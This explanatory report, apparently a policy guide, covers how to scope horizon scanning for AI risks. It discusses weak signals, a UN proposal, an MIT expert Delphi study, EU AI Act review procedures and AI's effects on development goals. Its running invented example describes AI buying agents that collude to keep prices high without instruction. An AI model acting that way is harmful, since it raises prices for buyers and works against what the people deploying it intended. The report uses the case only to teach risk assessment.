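# How to scope horizon scanning for AI risks: purpose, coverage, time frame, indicators and audience

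## What horizon scanning is and what must be decided before it starts

Horizon scanning means systematically searching for early signs of developments that may bring risks or opportunities, then sorting and assessing the results. Governments scan to prepare policy. Health services scan for medical devices still years away from use in hospitals, and conservation biologists publish a yearly list of threats to wildlife that few people have noticed. In December 2023, an advisory body to the United Nations proposed similar scanning for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Experts who discussed the proposal two months later found it too broad and listed the choices it had left open.

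Definitions of horizon scanning agree that it is a search for signs of change but differ on how far ahead to look, so the name alone doesn't tell a sponsor what time frame the scan will cover. The UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for civil servants, defines it as collecting insights on "emerging trends and weak signals of change". The same office's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) uses a definition from a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day, which adds that scanners should look beyond the parliamentary term. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of futures methods in research on invasive species, criticises many studies in that field for applying the name to near-term information gathering, and says that surveys of stakeholders' hot topics don't qualify either. But *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies*, by Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Mkwashi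 and colleagues (2026), includes products less than three years from the market, because a near change can still disrupt a health service that has not prepared for it.

It also doesn't specify how open the search is. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for issues nobody has listed, from issue-centred scanning, which gathers further signs that a listed issue is or isn't emerging.

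### How it differs from its neighbours

People often confuse horizon scanning with several other activities that deal with future or recent harm. An invented case helps to distinguish them. A doctoral student posts a paper about AI agents that buy goods for companies. In a simulated market, agents from rival firms bargain with each other thousands of times and end up keeping prices high, although nobody told them to. The experiment is small and no journal has accepted the paper.

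A horizon scanner's job is to find that paper among thousands and see that it might matter. She looks for a second sign, perhaps a start-up selling such agents to wholesalers, and writes half a page for a competition authority. She has not shown that real markets will go this way, and her job doesn't require it.

Monitoring starts once somebody has decided the issue deserves attention. A team might measure the monthly share of wholesale orders that AI agents place, and compare margins in the markets where those agents buy with margins elsewhere. Monitoring is similar to issue-centred scanning, but a monitoring team has already chosen its measure and tracks it repeatedly.

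A forecaster would assign a probability to a defined event, for example a 15% chance that a competition authority opens a case about colluding agents before 2030. Many forecasts come from models that project past trends. The Government Office for Science warns that such models assume the system works in a fixed way, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the system changes. A forecaster also needs a question, and somebody has to notice colluding agents before anyone can ask about them.

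Scenario writers describe several versions of 2035 without assigning probabilities to them. In one, AI agents from three suppliers handle most trade and prices rise slowly. In another, governments force every agent to keep a public log. A ministry can then test a draft law against each scenario.

Risk assessment combines likelihood with consequence. Suppose assessors see a 10% chance that the behaviour spreads to a market with €2 billion in yearly sales, where it would raise prices by 3%. The yearly loss would be €60 million if it spread, or €6 million in expectation. Assessors need a well-specified issue to make this calculation. Wintle and colleagues think formal risk analysis works best when the candidates are alike, as when assessors compare one invasive species with another. It works less well when they must compare ocean warming with a fungal disease in some snakes, and a raw list of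 AI issues is usually mixed in the same way.

Incident reporting happens last. A shop owner might find that she overpaid for a year because of her supplier's agent, and file a report. Her report is better evidence than anything the scanner had, but it comes after the damage.

### Weak signals

The student's paper is a weak signal, an early, incomplete sign of a possible change whose importance is still uncertain. The idea comes from business strategy. Ansoff (1975) wrote *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* after the Arab oil embargo had caught large companies unprepared. People had blamed earlier corporate surprises on a lack of modern forecasting and planning systems, but Ansoff pointed out that most of the firms caught by the oil crisis had such systems. Better predictions of the same kind were therefore unlikely to solve the problem, and strategy scholars turned to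 ways of noticing and using information that was still too vague to base a plan on.

Ansoff treated a signal's weakness as a matter of degree and described five levels of knowledge. At the first level, an observer senses only that some disruption is possible. Next she can name its source, and after that she begins to learn its nature, gravity and timing. In the example, a vague feeling that buying agents will change markets is at the first level. The paper names a mechanism, which moves the observer up a level or two, but she still learns almost nothing about when real prices would rise or by how much.

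Later writers defined the term inconsistently. Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, reviewed 152 papers and found that only 68 described weak signals, with the most common description appearing just five times. Using a cluster analysis of the keywords, they proposed that a signal is weak when it lies far from the observer's frame of reference. They give the example of Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who saw the launch of the iPhone in 2007 and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient. He had the information but didn't know about the subscription model that would make the phone affordable.

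If that is right, the same item can be weak for one person and strong for another. An economist who studies cartels would grasp the student's paper at once, while an engineer who tests AI models for dangerous knowledge might scroll past it. The definition is incomplete, though, because van Veen and Ortt do not measure the distance, although they suggest that future researchers may be able to.

Weak signals are also often wrong. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, point out that most data are noisy, so one odd item rarely justifies an alarm, and the extra evidence scanners look for may be ambiguous too. Few people have checked how often weak signals develop into significant issues. The best evidence in these sources concerns the 2009 conservation scan, which named 15 emerging topics. About a decade later,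 reviewers judged that five had clearly grown in importance, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had developed moderately, three had not emerged, and one had had little effect. When researchers questioned conservation organisations in 2010, 77% had not heard of microplastics as an issue.

That is a respectable record, and it shows that a scan can be ahead of its users. But Sutherland, who co-wrote the chapter reporting the result, worked on both the original scan and the review, and the review covered only the topics on the list. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to consider what such scans missed. For anyone concerned about AI risks, those misses are more worrying than the topics the scans caught.

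### The stages of a scan

Handbooks divide horizon scanning into different stages. Miles and colleagues list five, beginning with a framework that specifies the topics. The health-technology network EuroScan starts with detecting signals and ends with updating the results, and *Models of integrated care for older people with frailty* follows its method. Combined, these schemes give six stages: scoping, searching, filtering, ranking, assessing and reporting.

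The sponsors first scope the scan by settling its question and limits. The team then searches for material, by hand or with software. People can find unpublished work and conference gossip. Software covers far more text, but most tools rely on keywords, so the team needs some idea of what it is looking for. The team next filters out whatever fails criteria it set in advance, ranks what remains, and assesses what each item might lead to and how good the evidence is. Finally, it reports the results to somebody who can use them.

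The yearly conservation scan illustrates this sequence. Around 25 experts each search for several months and anonymously submit two to five issues, for a total of 50 to 125 candidates. All of them score every candidate for novelty, plausibility and possible impact. A shortlist of perhaps 30 goes back to the group, and each member investigates about five issues that she did not submit, usually outside her own field, hoping to bring fewer preconceptions. The group then meets to debate the issues, and members score them again in private. The top 15 appear in a journal. This method is a variant of the Delphi study, which surveys experts in several rounds and lets them revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous ones. The scan ranks issues twice, with assessment in between, so the six stages are a rough order that teams adapt.

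Reporting is the last step in horizon scanning, but it can matter more than that suggests. An Australian system that searches the web for news of animal and plant disease found a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm. The farm had earlier bought used equipment from an infected oyster farm in France, and further searching showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. The Australian government responded by requiring decontamination of all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. The report had reached an office with the power to act, and there was a specific rule for it to change.

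### Why scoping comes first

Scoping supplies the test of relevance that every later stage needs. According to Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, staff in medical scanning search as widely as they can, collect a vast amount of material, and then screen it against the scope of the scan. Without a scope, they would have no way to narrow the material down.

Software does not remove this dependence. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reorders search results to put the likely useful ones first. In tests, it could in theory save about 65% of the manual reading while still finding 95% of the relevant documents. But a person must first mark at least three documents as relevant, and the tool then looks for others with similar text. If those three all concern what new AI models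 can do in a laboratory, the tool will probably rank the paper on bargaining agents near the bottom. The 95% figure would not reflect that loss, because the testers counted as relevant only documents that human reviewers had already accepted.

Deciding the scope late also wastes time. Suppose a team gathers 4,000 items on "AI risks" and spends five minutes on each. That takes 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one person. If the sponsor then says she wanted effects on schools in poor countries, someone has to reread most of the items, including all those the first reader rejected.

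The most common mistake in setting a scope is making it too broad or too narrow. Scanners at the US Forest Service began with "natural resources and the environment", found in a trial search that this was far too broad, and narrowed it to "forests". The Government Office for Science warns against scopes that are too narrow. A team that studies the future of the car, rather than transport or mobility, will probably miss the wider changes that make cars matter less.

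A serious objection to setting a scope in advance is that a tight one could make a scan miss what it exists to find, which is what nobody has thought of. Schmidt and colleagues contrast scanning with evidence reviews, which start from a defined topic, whereas scanners often search beyond the known domain. The objection is a reason not to fix a list of topics. It has less force against fixing the question, the tests for relevance and the intended user, all of which a team can settle while leaving the topics open. The Forest Service case also suggests a sensible compromise, in which a team sets a scope, tries it on a small search and revises it before the full scan.

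Sponsors cannot leave these choices to a technique. Miles and colleagues favour using AI in most parts of a scan but see little room for it here, because setting goals means weighing values and interests against each other. They add that a scan's function determines much else about it, including its budget, whom it reports to, and whether it has a separate channel for urgent news. Readers can't always tell afterwards what was decided. According to *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, the field still lacks standard guidance on reporting how scanners identified, selected and prioritised what they found.

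### How the question arose for AI

Scoping a scan is harder for AI than for forests or oysters. Much of the concern is about general-purpose AI, which can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. A hospital, a bank and an army may all use the same system at the same time, so choosing "AI" as the topic hardly narrows the search.

The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), proposed seven functions for international institutions and split them into 15 tasks. It described the second task, horizon scanning, in one sentence, which said the UN should prepare a report that "identifies risks that transcend borders and can potentially affect all jurisdictions". The body thought this would take six to twelve months to set up. Classifying the risk of AI models and monitoring compliance with international law were separate tasks, and reporting incidents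 belonged to another function.

The plan's best-known detail, its six-month interval, comes from a different passage. In it, the UN AI Advisory Body described a wider expert process, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would give policymakers scientific findings "say every six months". The sentence on horizon scanning gives no interval. A third passage calls for horizon scanning of "unanticipated consequences" as AI systems enter more diverse and untested settings, which is a different task from the one in the table. For example, a welfare office in one country might adopt an AI system that wrongly cuts off benefits. That is an unanticipated consequence in an untested setting, but not obviously a risk that crosses borders. Someone working from the table could discard it, while someone working from the third passage would put it near the top.

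On 28 February 2024, the Royal Society (Britain's academy of sciences), the research programme Responsible AI UK and the UN advisory body that drafted the seven functions hosted a workshop in London on four of them. The Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* (2024) summarises the discussion. Royal Society staff drafted it as feedback to the advisory body. According to a note at the front, it does not necessarily represent the views of any participant or organisation, so it can't be taken as the Royal Society's position.

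The summary calls horizon scanning and risk assessment "broad as written" and lists what a fuller proposal could specify. One item is the purpose, such as anticipating risks, regulation, or the impact on particular Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The SDGs are 17 goals that UN member states adopted in 2015 for 2030, each with targets and official indicators. Another item is whether the scan applies to the technology's development, access to it, its deployment or its downstream impact. The remaining items are frequency, time frames, indicators and metrics, scope, and audience. Scope is an odd item to list separately, since deciding the others largely decides it.

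The workshop's list compares well with the scoping questions that Wintle and colleagues recommend. Both cover purpose, breadth of the field, time frame and eventual users. Wintle and colleagues, who are conservationists, also ask about geography. A global body may still need to consider this because, according to the Royal Society summary, people in different settings may judge the same system's usefulness and risk differently. The workshop adds frequency and indicators, which a single exercise could do without but which make sense for a standing UN function that would report repeatedly.

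Participants also raised the possibility that the UN should bring together the findings of others instead of running a conventional scan. They asked how a new scan would differ from existing work such as the OECD's expert group on AI futures. In the related task of incident reporting, it was unclear whether an "incident" included a near miss. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI, but any body that scans for AI risks, inside or outside the UN, still has to make six choices.

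| Choice | Question to settle before the scan starts |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Should the scan anticipate risks, support regulation, or track effects on particular SDGs? |
| Coverage | Does it follow the development of AI, access to it, its deployment, or its downstream effects on people, institutions, economies and the environment? |
| Time horizon | How far into the future do the scanners look? |
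| Reporting interval | How often do they report, and what would justify an extra report? |
| Indicators | What do they measure, and what would a change in it mean? |
| Audience | Who will use the results: scientists, policymakers or the wider public? |

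## Purpose: anticipating risks or supporting regulation

A sponsor who wants to anticipate risks asks the scanners what could go wrong that nobody is watching. A sponsor who wants to support regulation asks which rule should change, and when. Either might be glad to hear about the student's paper on bargaining agents, but they would need different evidence about it and a different document at the end. (Tracking effects on particular SDGs is another possible purpose.)

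When the purpose is to anticipate risks, one small experiment with a plausible mechanism is enough evidence to include an issue. The product is a short list of issues, with a few lines on why each might matter and where to look next. Most of them will turn out not to matter. The sponsor has to accept this from the start, because scanners who get into trouble for false alarms will soon report only what everyone already knows.

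A regulator can do very little with such a list. A new rule costs firms money, and they can challenge it in court or lobby ministers to drop it. Their lawyers will ask how often the harm happens, whether existing law already covers it, and whether the rule would reduce it. One student's simulation can't be used to answer any of these questions. So a regulatory scan produces either a case for changing a particular provision or a reasoned finding that it can stay as it is.

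The purpose also affects which issues scanners should discard. Someone scanning for a regulator can reasonably drop an issue that existing law covers. Dropping it from an anticipatory scan would often be a mistake, because a law can exist for years without anyone checking whether people obey it.

### When a signal justifies a response

Cost-benefit analysis offers a simple test. Investigate or act on a signal when

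p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the problem is real, L is the loss that responding would prevent if the problem is real, and c is the cost of responding. The test is the same for both purposes, but c is usually far lower for looking into a problem than for regulating it.

In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, bargaining agents had a 10% chance of costing buyers €60 million a year, an expected loss of €6 million. Suppose a competition authority could have an analyst investigate for €100,000, also an invented figure. The investigation passes easily, and would pass at any probability above c/L, which is about 0.17%, or one in 600.

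This is why anticipation can tolerate false alarms. If the probability of a real risk is 10%, nine out of ten such investigations would find nothing. But all ten would cost €1 million in total, and finding the one real case could save €60 million.

Now suppose the authority considers making every firm that uses buying agents keep a log and have it audited. If 4,000 firms each pay €10,000 a year, c is €40 million. The expected benefit is still €6 million, so the rule isn't justified. It would be justified only if p rose above 67%. The same signal therefore justifies an investigation but not a rule, so it is reasonable for a scanner to report it and for a regulator to decline to legislate.

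These sums overstate the investigation's value, because finding out about a harm doesn't prevent it. If the agents do raise prices, the rule saves €60 million and costs €40 million, a net gain of €20 million. An investigation that always reached the right answer would have a 10% chance of leading to that gain, so it would be worth €2 million. That is still 20 times its cost, but only if the authority always acts on what it learns. If the authority acts one time in 20, the investigation is worth €100,000, the same as it costs. If it acts less often, the investigation costs more than it is worth, even if the analyst is always right.

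The test also requires losses to be expressed in money, but a wrongly refused asylum claim has no obvious price. It also becomes unreliable when the loss, L, is very large. A one-in-10,000 chance of a €1 trillion loss has an expected cost of €100 million, which would justify almost any investigation and many rules. The answer depends on the probability, but nobody can reliably tell a one-in-10,000 chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

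### The MIT Delphi study

Many AI risks have no track record from which to calculate p, so sponsors usually have to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a large Delphi study that did this. The core team, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in further rounds in October and November. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

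The researchers fixed a list of 24 risks in advance, drawn from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. On the scale published by MIT FutureTech, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable such as global democratic collapse. The experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

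Without new safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic safeguards, both fell to about 12%. Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

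There are good reasons to suspect that these startling numbers are too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and that earlier research found domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Only 163 of the 826 people the team invited directly or through other participants completed the survey, and those who chose to take part may be more worried about AI risks than their colleagues.

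If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. But Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high combined probability, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they did not ask about the combination.

The order of the risks is not very firm either. The top five had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, a difference too small to guide a budget. The ranking also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI came 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts, including those without relevant expertise, chose the three risks that most concerned them. The study is decent evidence that specialists consider a broad group of risks serious, but a sponsor can't use it to decide whether to worry more about competition between AI developers or about concentrated power.

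The more serious gap for a regulator is that the study estimates p and gives some idea of L, but provides nothing about c. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks and would probably trigger mandatory safeguards. They may be right, but they didn't ask which safeguards would work or what those would cost. They deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" efforts brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. Legislators therefore can't use the estimates to decide which provision to change, even if they accept all of them.

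The purpose is anticipation, but the exercise may not count as horizon scanning, because nobody searched for anything new. A risk could reach the list only if somebody had already written it into a framework, which is nearly the opposite of looking for weak signals. In the yearly conservation scan, by contrast, the experts begin by submitting issues of their own.

The study's 24 categories are broad enough to include new developments. The student's paper, for example, would fit under "multi-agent risks", which includes collusion between AI systems. But that category also includes cascading failures and new security vulnerabilities, so a competition authority could not infer anything about wholesale prices from a high score for it.

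Another problem with fixing everything in advance is that a list can include an unfamiliar risk that the scoring method makes almost impossible to assess. AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could be harmed, was on the list, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale covered it. The researchers told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which the experts found difficult. The researchers left the results out of their main figures and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

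The study is best seen as the ranking stage of a scan, carried out thoroughly on the results of other people's searches. An organisation that has a long list of issues but no priorities needs this kind of ranking. If an organisation worries that its list is missing issues, it would have to add an opening round in which experts nominate them.

### Acting too early or too late

Regulators can wait for better evidence than an anticipatory scan provides, but waiting can make a technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are visible, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological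 change*, consider AI an especially clear case because its social risks are hard to forecast until companies deploy it at scale.

Continuing the invented example shows how this affects the threshold. The possible loss stays at €60 million a year throughout.

| When the authority decides on the rule | p | p × L | c | Does the rule pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, with one small experiment | 10% | €6 million | €40 million | No |
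| After two years of market data | 80% | €48 million | €40 million | Yes |
| After six years, when most wholesalers depend on the agents | 95% | €57 million | €90 million | No |

Better evidence raises p, and growing dependence raises c. In this example, the rule is worth making for a period in the middle, but other cases may have no such period. If firms had adopted the agents faster, c might have passed €48 million before the market data arrived.

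In the International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act before the evidence is clear may impose a measure that turns out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait, people may be harmed in the meantime. Collingridge was concerned with how hard an established technology is to change, whereas the evidence dilemma would remain even if change were easy. In the table, buyers could lose €120 million while an authority waits two years for the data to make its case.

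One expert surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues said it isn't always true that law must lag behind technology, because legislators can write laws that don't depend on a particular technology. If competition law already banned the outcome, however firms produced it, the authority wouldn't need a new rule for buying agents. This approach works for harms that legislators can describe in advance, but it helps less with harms nobody has thought of, which an anticipatory scan is meant to find.

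Legislators can also make a law easier to change by setting dates for reviewing it or letting officials update a list without reopening the whole text. This reduces the political and administrative effort included in c, but firms still have to pay for compliance.

### From signal to rule in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has several such procedures. Article 5 lists banned practices, and Annex III lists high-risk uses that carry extra requirements for developers and users. According to its *Article 112* page, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must assess once a year whether either list needs amending. It sends its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

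The Commission can amend Annex III through a delegated act, without the full legislative procedure, although the Parliament or the Council can object. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first of the yearly reviews, a new use must fall within one of the annex's eight existing areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement. It must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The Commission says this risk must be demonstrable, and that "technological novelty or public concern" alone is not enough. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that people would remain as well protected without the listing.

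The bargaining agents would not qualify for Annex III. Wholesale buying isn't one of its eight areas, and higher prices for shop owners are not obviously a matter of health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission can't add a new area by delegated act, and its report on whether the areas need changing isn't due until August 2028. Someone scanning for Annex III could therefore discard the student's paper, but someone scanning for risks nobody is monitoring should send it to a competition authority.

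The bans are harder to change because only new legislation can change them. The Commission looks for practices that undermine EU values or rights and aren't on the current list, then checks whether other EU law leaves a gap.

The Commission adopted its first review on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act came into force. It had consulted member states, held a wider public consultation and analysed databases of AI incidents. The meetings with national officials were in May and June 2025. Most of the states at the meeting on bans saw no need to amend them at that stage, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many took the same view of the high-risk list.

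Their reason was the evidence dilemma. A yearly review was meant to keep the law up to date, but in the first year the states had almost no experience from which to judge whether the lists worked. The bans had applied only since February 2025, enforcement would not begin until August 2026, and the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

One suggestion from this consultation shows how much the two purposes can differ. A member state proposed considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure, compromise databases or threaten fundamental rights. The European Commission thought existing EU laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, and marked the issue for further monitoring. A few months after the consultation, the experts in the MIT study put weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe of their 24 risks. These judgements are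 compatible because the experts were estimating how bad the harm could be, while the Commission was asking whether the AI Act had a gap that other laws didn't fill.

The list of bans did grow soon afterwards, but by a different route. In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act. It added bans on AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

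The wording of these bans shows how much more specific regulation has to be than an entry in a scan. For a scan, it could be enough to report that AI tools that undress people in photographs are spreading. The legislators had to decide what to do about a general image generator that somebody misuses. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans supplying a system if such images are its purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Separate wording covers the people who use the system. To support a decision like that, a scan would need evidence about how the tools work and which safeguards prevent such images.

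The same package postponed many of the high-risk obligations to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Companies gain time to comply, but the Commission will also wait longer for the practical experience that member states said they needed. The next yearly reviews may face the same difficulty as the first.

The Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send alerts outside the yearly timetable. Under Article 90 as adopted in 2024, the panel can send a reasoned alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert doesn't change any rule, but it can lead the Commission to use its existing powers to request documents, evaluate a model and request measures, which are listed in the index on the Future of Life Institute's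 *Article 112* page.

This is the EU procedure closest to anticipation. The panel needs grounds for suspicion, a lower standard than the demonstrable risk required for Annex III. The immediate burden is that of an inquiry, so c in the threshold test is small and p can be small too. But the panel's alerts concern general-purpose models, so the procedure would not apply to a welfare office's simple scoring program that wrongly cut off benefits, however strong the evidence.

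### Desirable policies and probable ones

Even a signal with good evidence and a suitable procedure may have no effect if politicians don't want to act. Ojanen and colleagues tried to measure this in mid-2024 with a policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method that maps disagreement about policy instead of pushing experts towards consensus. They surveyed 29 European specialists in two rounds and asked them to rate how probable and how desirable statements about the future were.

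The experts' ratings of desirability and likelihood often differed. The researchers report that 86% of respondents thought it desirable to have robust global institutions or treaties on AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. The experts also rated citizen panels and similar forms of participation as more desirable than likely. 81% thought AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation, and 86% considered this undesirable.

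When asked what would keep EU regulation up to date, 84% of the experts rated sufficient resources for enforcement as important. Updating the rules through delegated and similar acts came next. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, came last, although the EU has promoted them for this purpose. Some experts wanted the AI Office to have a stronger mandate for horizon scanning, but these results suggest that a regulator would gain little from more warnings without more staff to follow them up.

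Only 19 people answered the survey's second round. Just one was from industry, and seven had not taken part in the first round. The researchers didn't show the panel the full first-round results, so the experts could not revise their answers in the usual way. With about 20 people answering each question, one person changes a result by roughly five percentage points. That is far too little to explain the gap on global institutions, but it could change the order of the less popular options.

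It makes sense for a scan that supports regulation to report how likely a policy is to pass as well as how useful it would be. An official with time to prepare only one amendment may reasonably choose the one that can pass. Filtering policies by their chance of passing would harm an anticipatory scan, because it would remove risks whose remedies look politically hopeless today. Political prospects can change faster than the risks themselves. At the May 2025 meeting, most member states saw no need to change the EU's list of bans, but 14 months later the list had two more bans.

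### Lists that nobody uses

Critics of open-ended anticipation argue that without a regulator's question it produces lists nobody uses. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reports that an expert group on AI futures at the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, identified 38 potential risks and 66 possible policies. No ministry can work on 66 policies at once. The group prioritised and published ten risks and ten policies, but these are still very general. One of the policies is to "mitigate excessive power concentration". A competition official would still have to work out which power, in which market, and what she could legally do about it.

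The objection is right that it matters whether findings are used. In the invented example, even an investigation with excellent prospects would be worthless if the authority acted on fewer than one finding in 20. A scan that nobody reads is worse than no scan, because it costs money and lets the sponsor believe somebody is keeping watch.

But making scanners start from a regulator's question is a poor remedy, because regulators tend to ask about the rules they already have. If the EU scanned only for possible additions to Annex III, its scanners would ignore everything outside the eight areas that legislators chose before the Act came into force. Most of the organisations later questioned had never heard of microplastics when conservationists put the issue on their 2009 list, so they could hardly have asked for it.

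A list needs a recipient who has to respond. When an open search turned up the report of second-hand sales of oyster equipment from France, Australian officials hadn't asked anyone about such sales, but they had authority over imports and tightened the rules on used equipment. A sponsor can arrange something similar by naming, for each item, a person who must decide within a few months whether to investigate it, pass it on or drop it, and must record the reason. The EU handled the malware proposal in a modest version of this way. The proposal didn't lead the Commission to recommend a ban, but the Commission recorded why and can reconsider at each yearly review.

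A horizon scan can also be open-ended when its user is known. In 2024, a working group of the IEEE, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards, ran a scan to inform a planned standard on safeguards for AI models. The group would use the results to write the standard, but it had not yet decided which risks to address. The scan covered subjects as different as privacy and society's dependence on cloud computing.

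## Purpose: tracking effects on particular Sustainable Development Goals

A team can start a scan from a goal that governments have already agreed on, such as teaching every child to read, and work back to ask whether AI is helping, hurting or making no difference. In scans meant to anticipate risks or support regulation, teams start from AI and ask what it might do. A team working back from the reading goal would start with village schools where nobody uses AI and try to find out why, whereas a team looking for AI harms would probably ignore those schools.

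### From an AI tutor to an official statistic

Target 4.1 of the SDGs calls for free, good-quality primary and secondary education for all children. The official measure, given in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2025* (2025), is indicator 4.1.1, the proportion of pupils who reach at least a minimum level in reading and mathematics. It is measured in grade 2 or 3, at the end of primary school and at the end of lower secondary school.

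If a ministry buys an AI tutor to raise that proportion, schools need electricity, devices and an internet connection before anyone can use it. Pupils then have to practise with the tutor instead of getting it to write their homework, and the practice has to improve their reading enough to bring more of them up to the minimum level. Finally, the country has to run a test that meets the UN's technical conditions and report the results. Without that test, the indicator would not show any improvement even if the tutor worked.

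Many other things affect the same number, such as teachers going on strike, a war closing schools, or a new government serving free lunches. If the poorest children start attending school for the first time, the proportion of pupils who read well may fall even though no child reads any worse.

A before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence of AI's effect. Suppose the proportion of pupils at the minimum level rises from 40% to 46% in provinces with the tutor, and from 40% to 44% in similar provinces without it. The tutor then accounts for about two of the six percentage points, if the two groups of provinces would otherwise have changed by the same amount. They probably wouldn't have if the ministry chose the richer provinces first. Choosing the schools by lottery would largely solve this problem.

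### Counting links between AI and the targets

Most early work on AI and the SDGs didn't attempt such comparisons. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each of the 169 targets. They served as their own experts. For each goal, one or more of them searched the literature, a colleague who had not taken part in that search challenged the findings, and they discussed the evidence until they agreed. They needed only one published study to record a link, although most targets had several.

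"The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals" reports evidence that AI could help with 134 of the Goals' 169 targets (79%) and hinder 59 (35%). These add up to 193, so at least 24 targets are on both lists. One of them is ending extreme poverty. AI can help aid agencies find poor areas in satellite images, but it may also raise the qualifications people need to get a job.

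Vinuesa and colleagues then weighted each link by its best evidence, from 1 for a rigorous study with widely applicable results down to 0.25 for pure theory. This reduced the share of targets helped to 71% and the share hindered to 23%. The evidence of harm was weaker, but they warn against concluding that harm is rarer, because researchers and companies have an interest in publishing positive results and finding harms may require longer studies.

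The main problem with these counts is that they ignore the size of each effect. Suppose AI prevents 50,000 deaths a year under one target and slightly slows progress on ten others. The count would be one target helped and ten hindered. The weights don't fix this, because they measure the quality of the evidence, and a rigorous study of a trivial effect gets the full weight of 1.

The one-study rule also means that the counts partly measure how much researchers have published. New studies can add links to a target but can hardly remove them. Counting target by target hides effects that pass from one goal to another, as when AI speeds up economic growth in a way that widens inequality. Some of the links are loose. For instance, one example of energy demand that could hold back the goals is Bitcoin, which isn't AI. The map appeared almost three years before ChatGPT, so it covers little about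 general-purpose AI.

It still works as a checklist. Even with such a generous rule, 35 targets had no published evidence of any benefit from AI, and a scanner might ask whether AI can't help with those targets or nobody has studied whether it can.

Later researchers tried to refine the exercise. *Assessing whether artificial intelligence is an enabler or an inhibitor of sustainability* (Gupta, Langhans and colleagues, 2021) summarises a panel discussion that partly concerned how to judge AI's relevance to individual indicators. *The Impact of AI in Sustainable Development Goal Implementation* reports a two-round Delphi study in which experts were positive overall about AI's role. Experts can say whether they expect an effect to be large, but their scores are still opinions about unmeasured effects.

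### Measuring an effect

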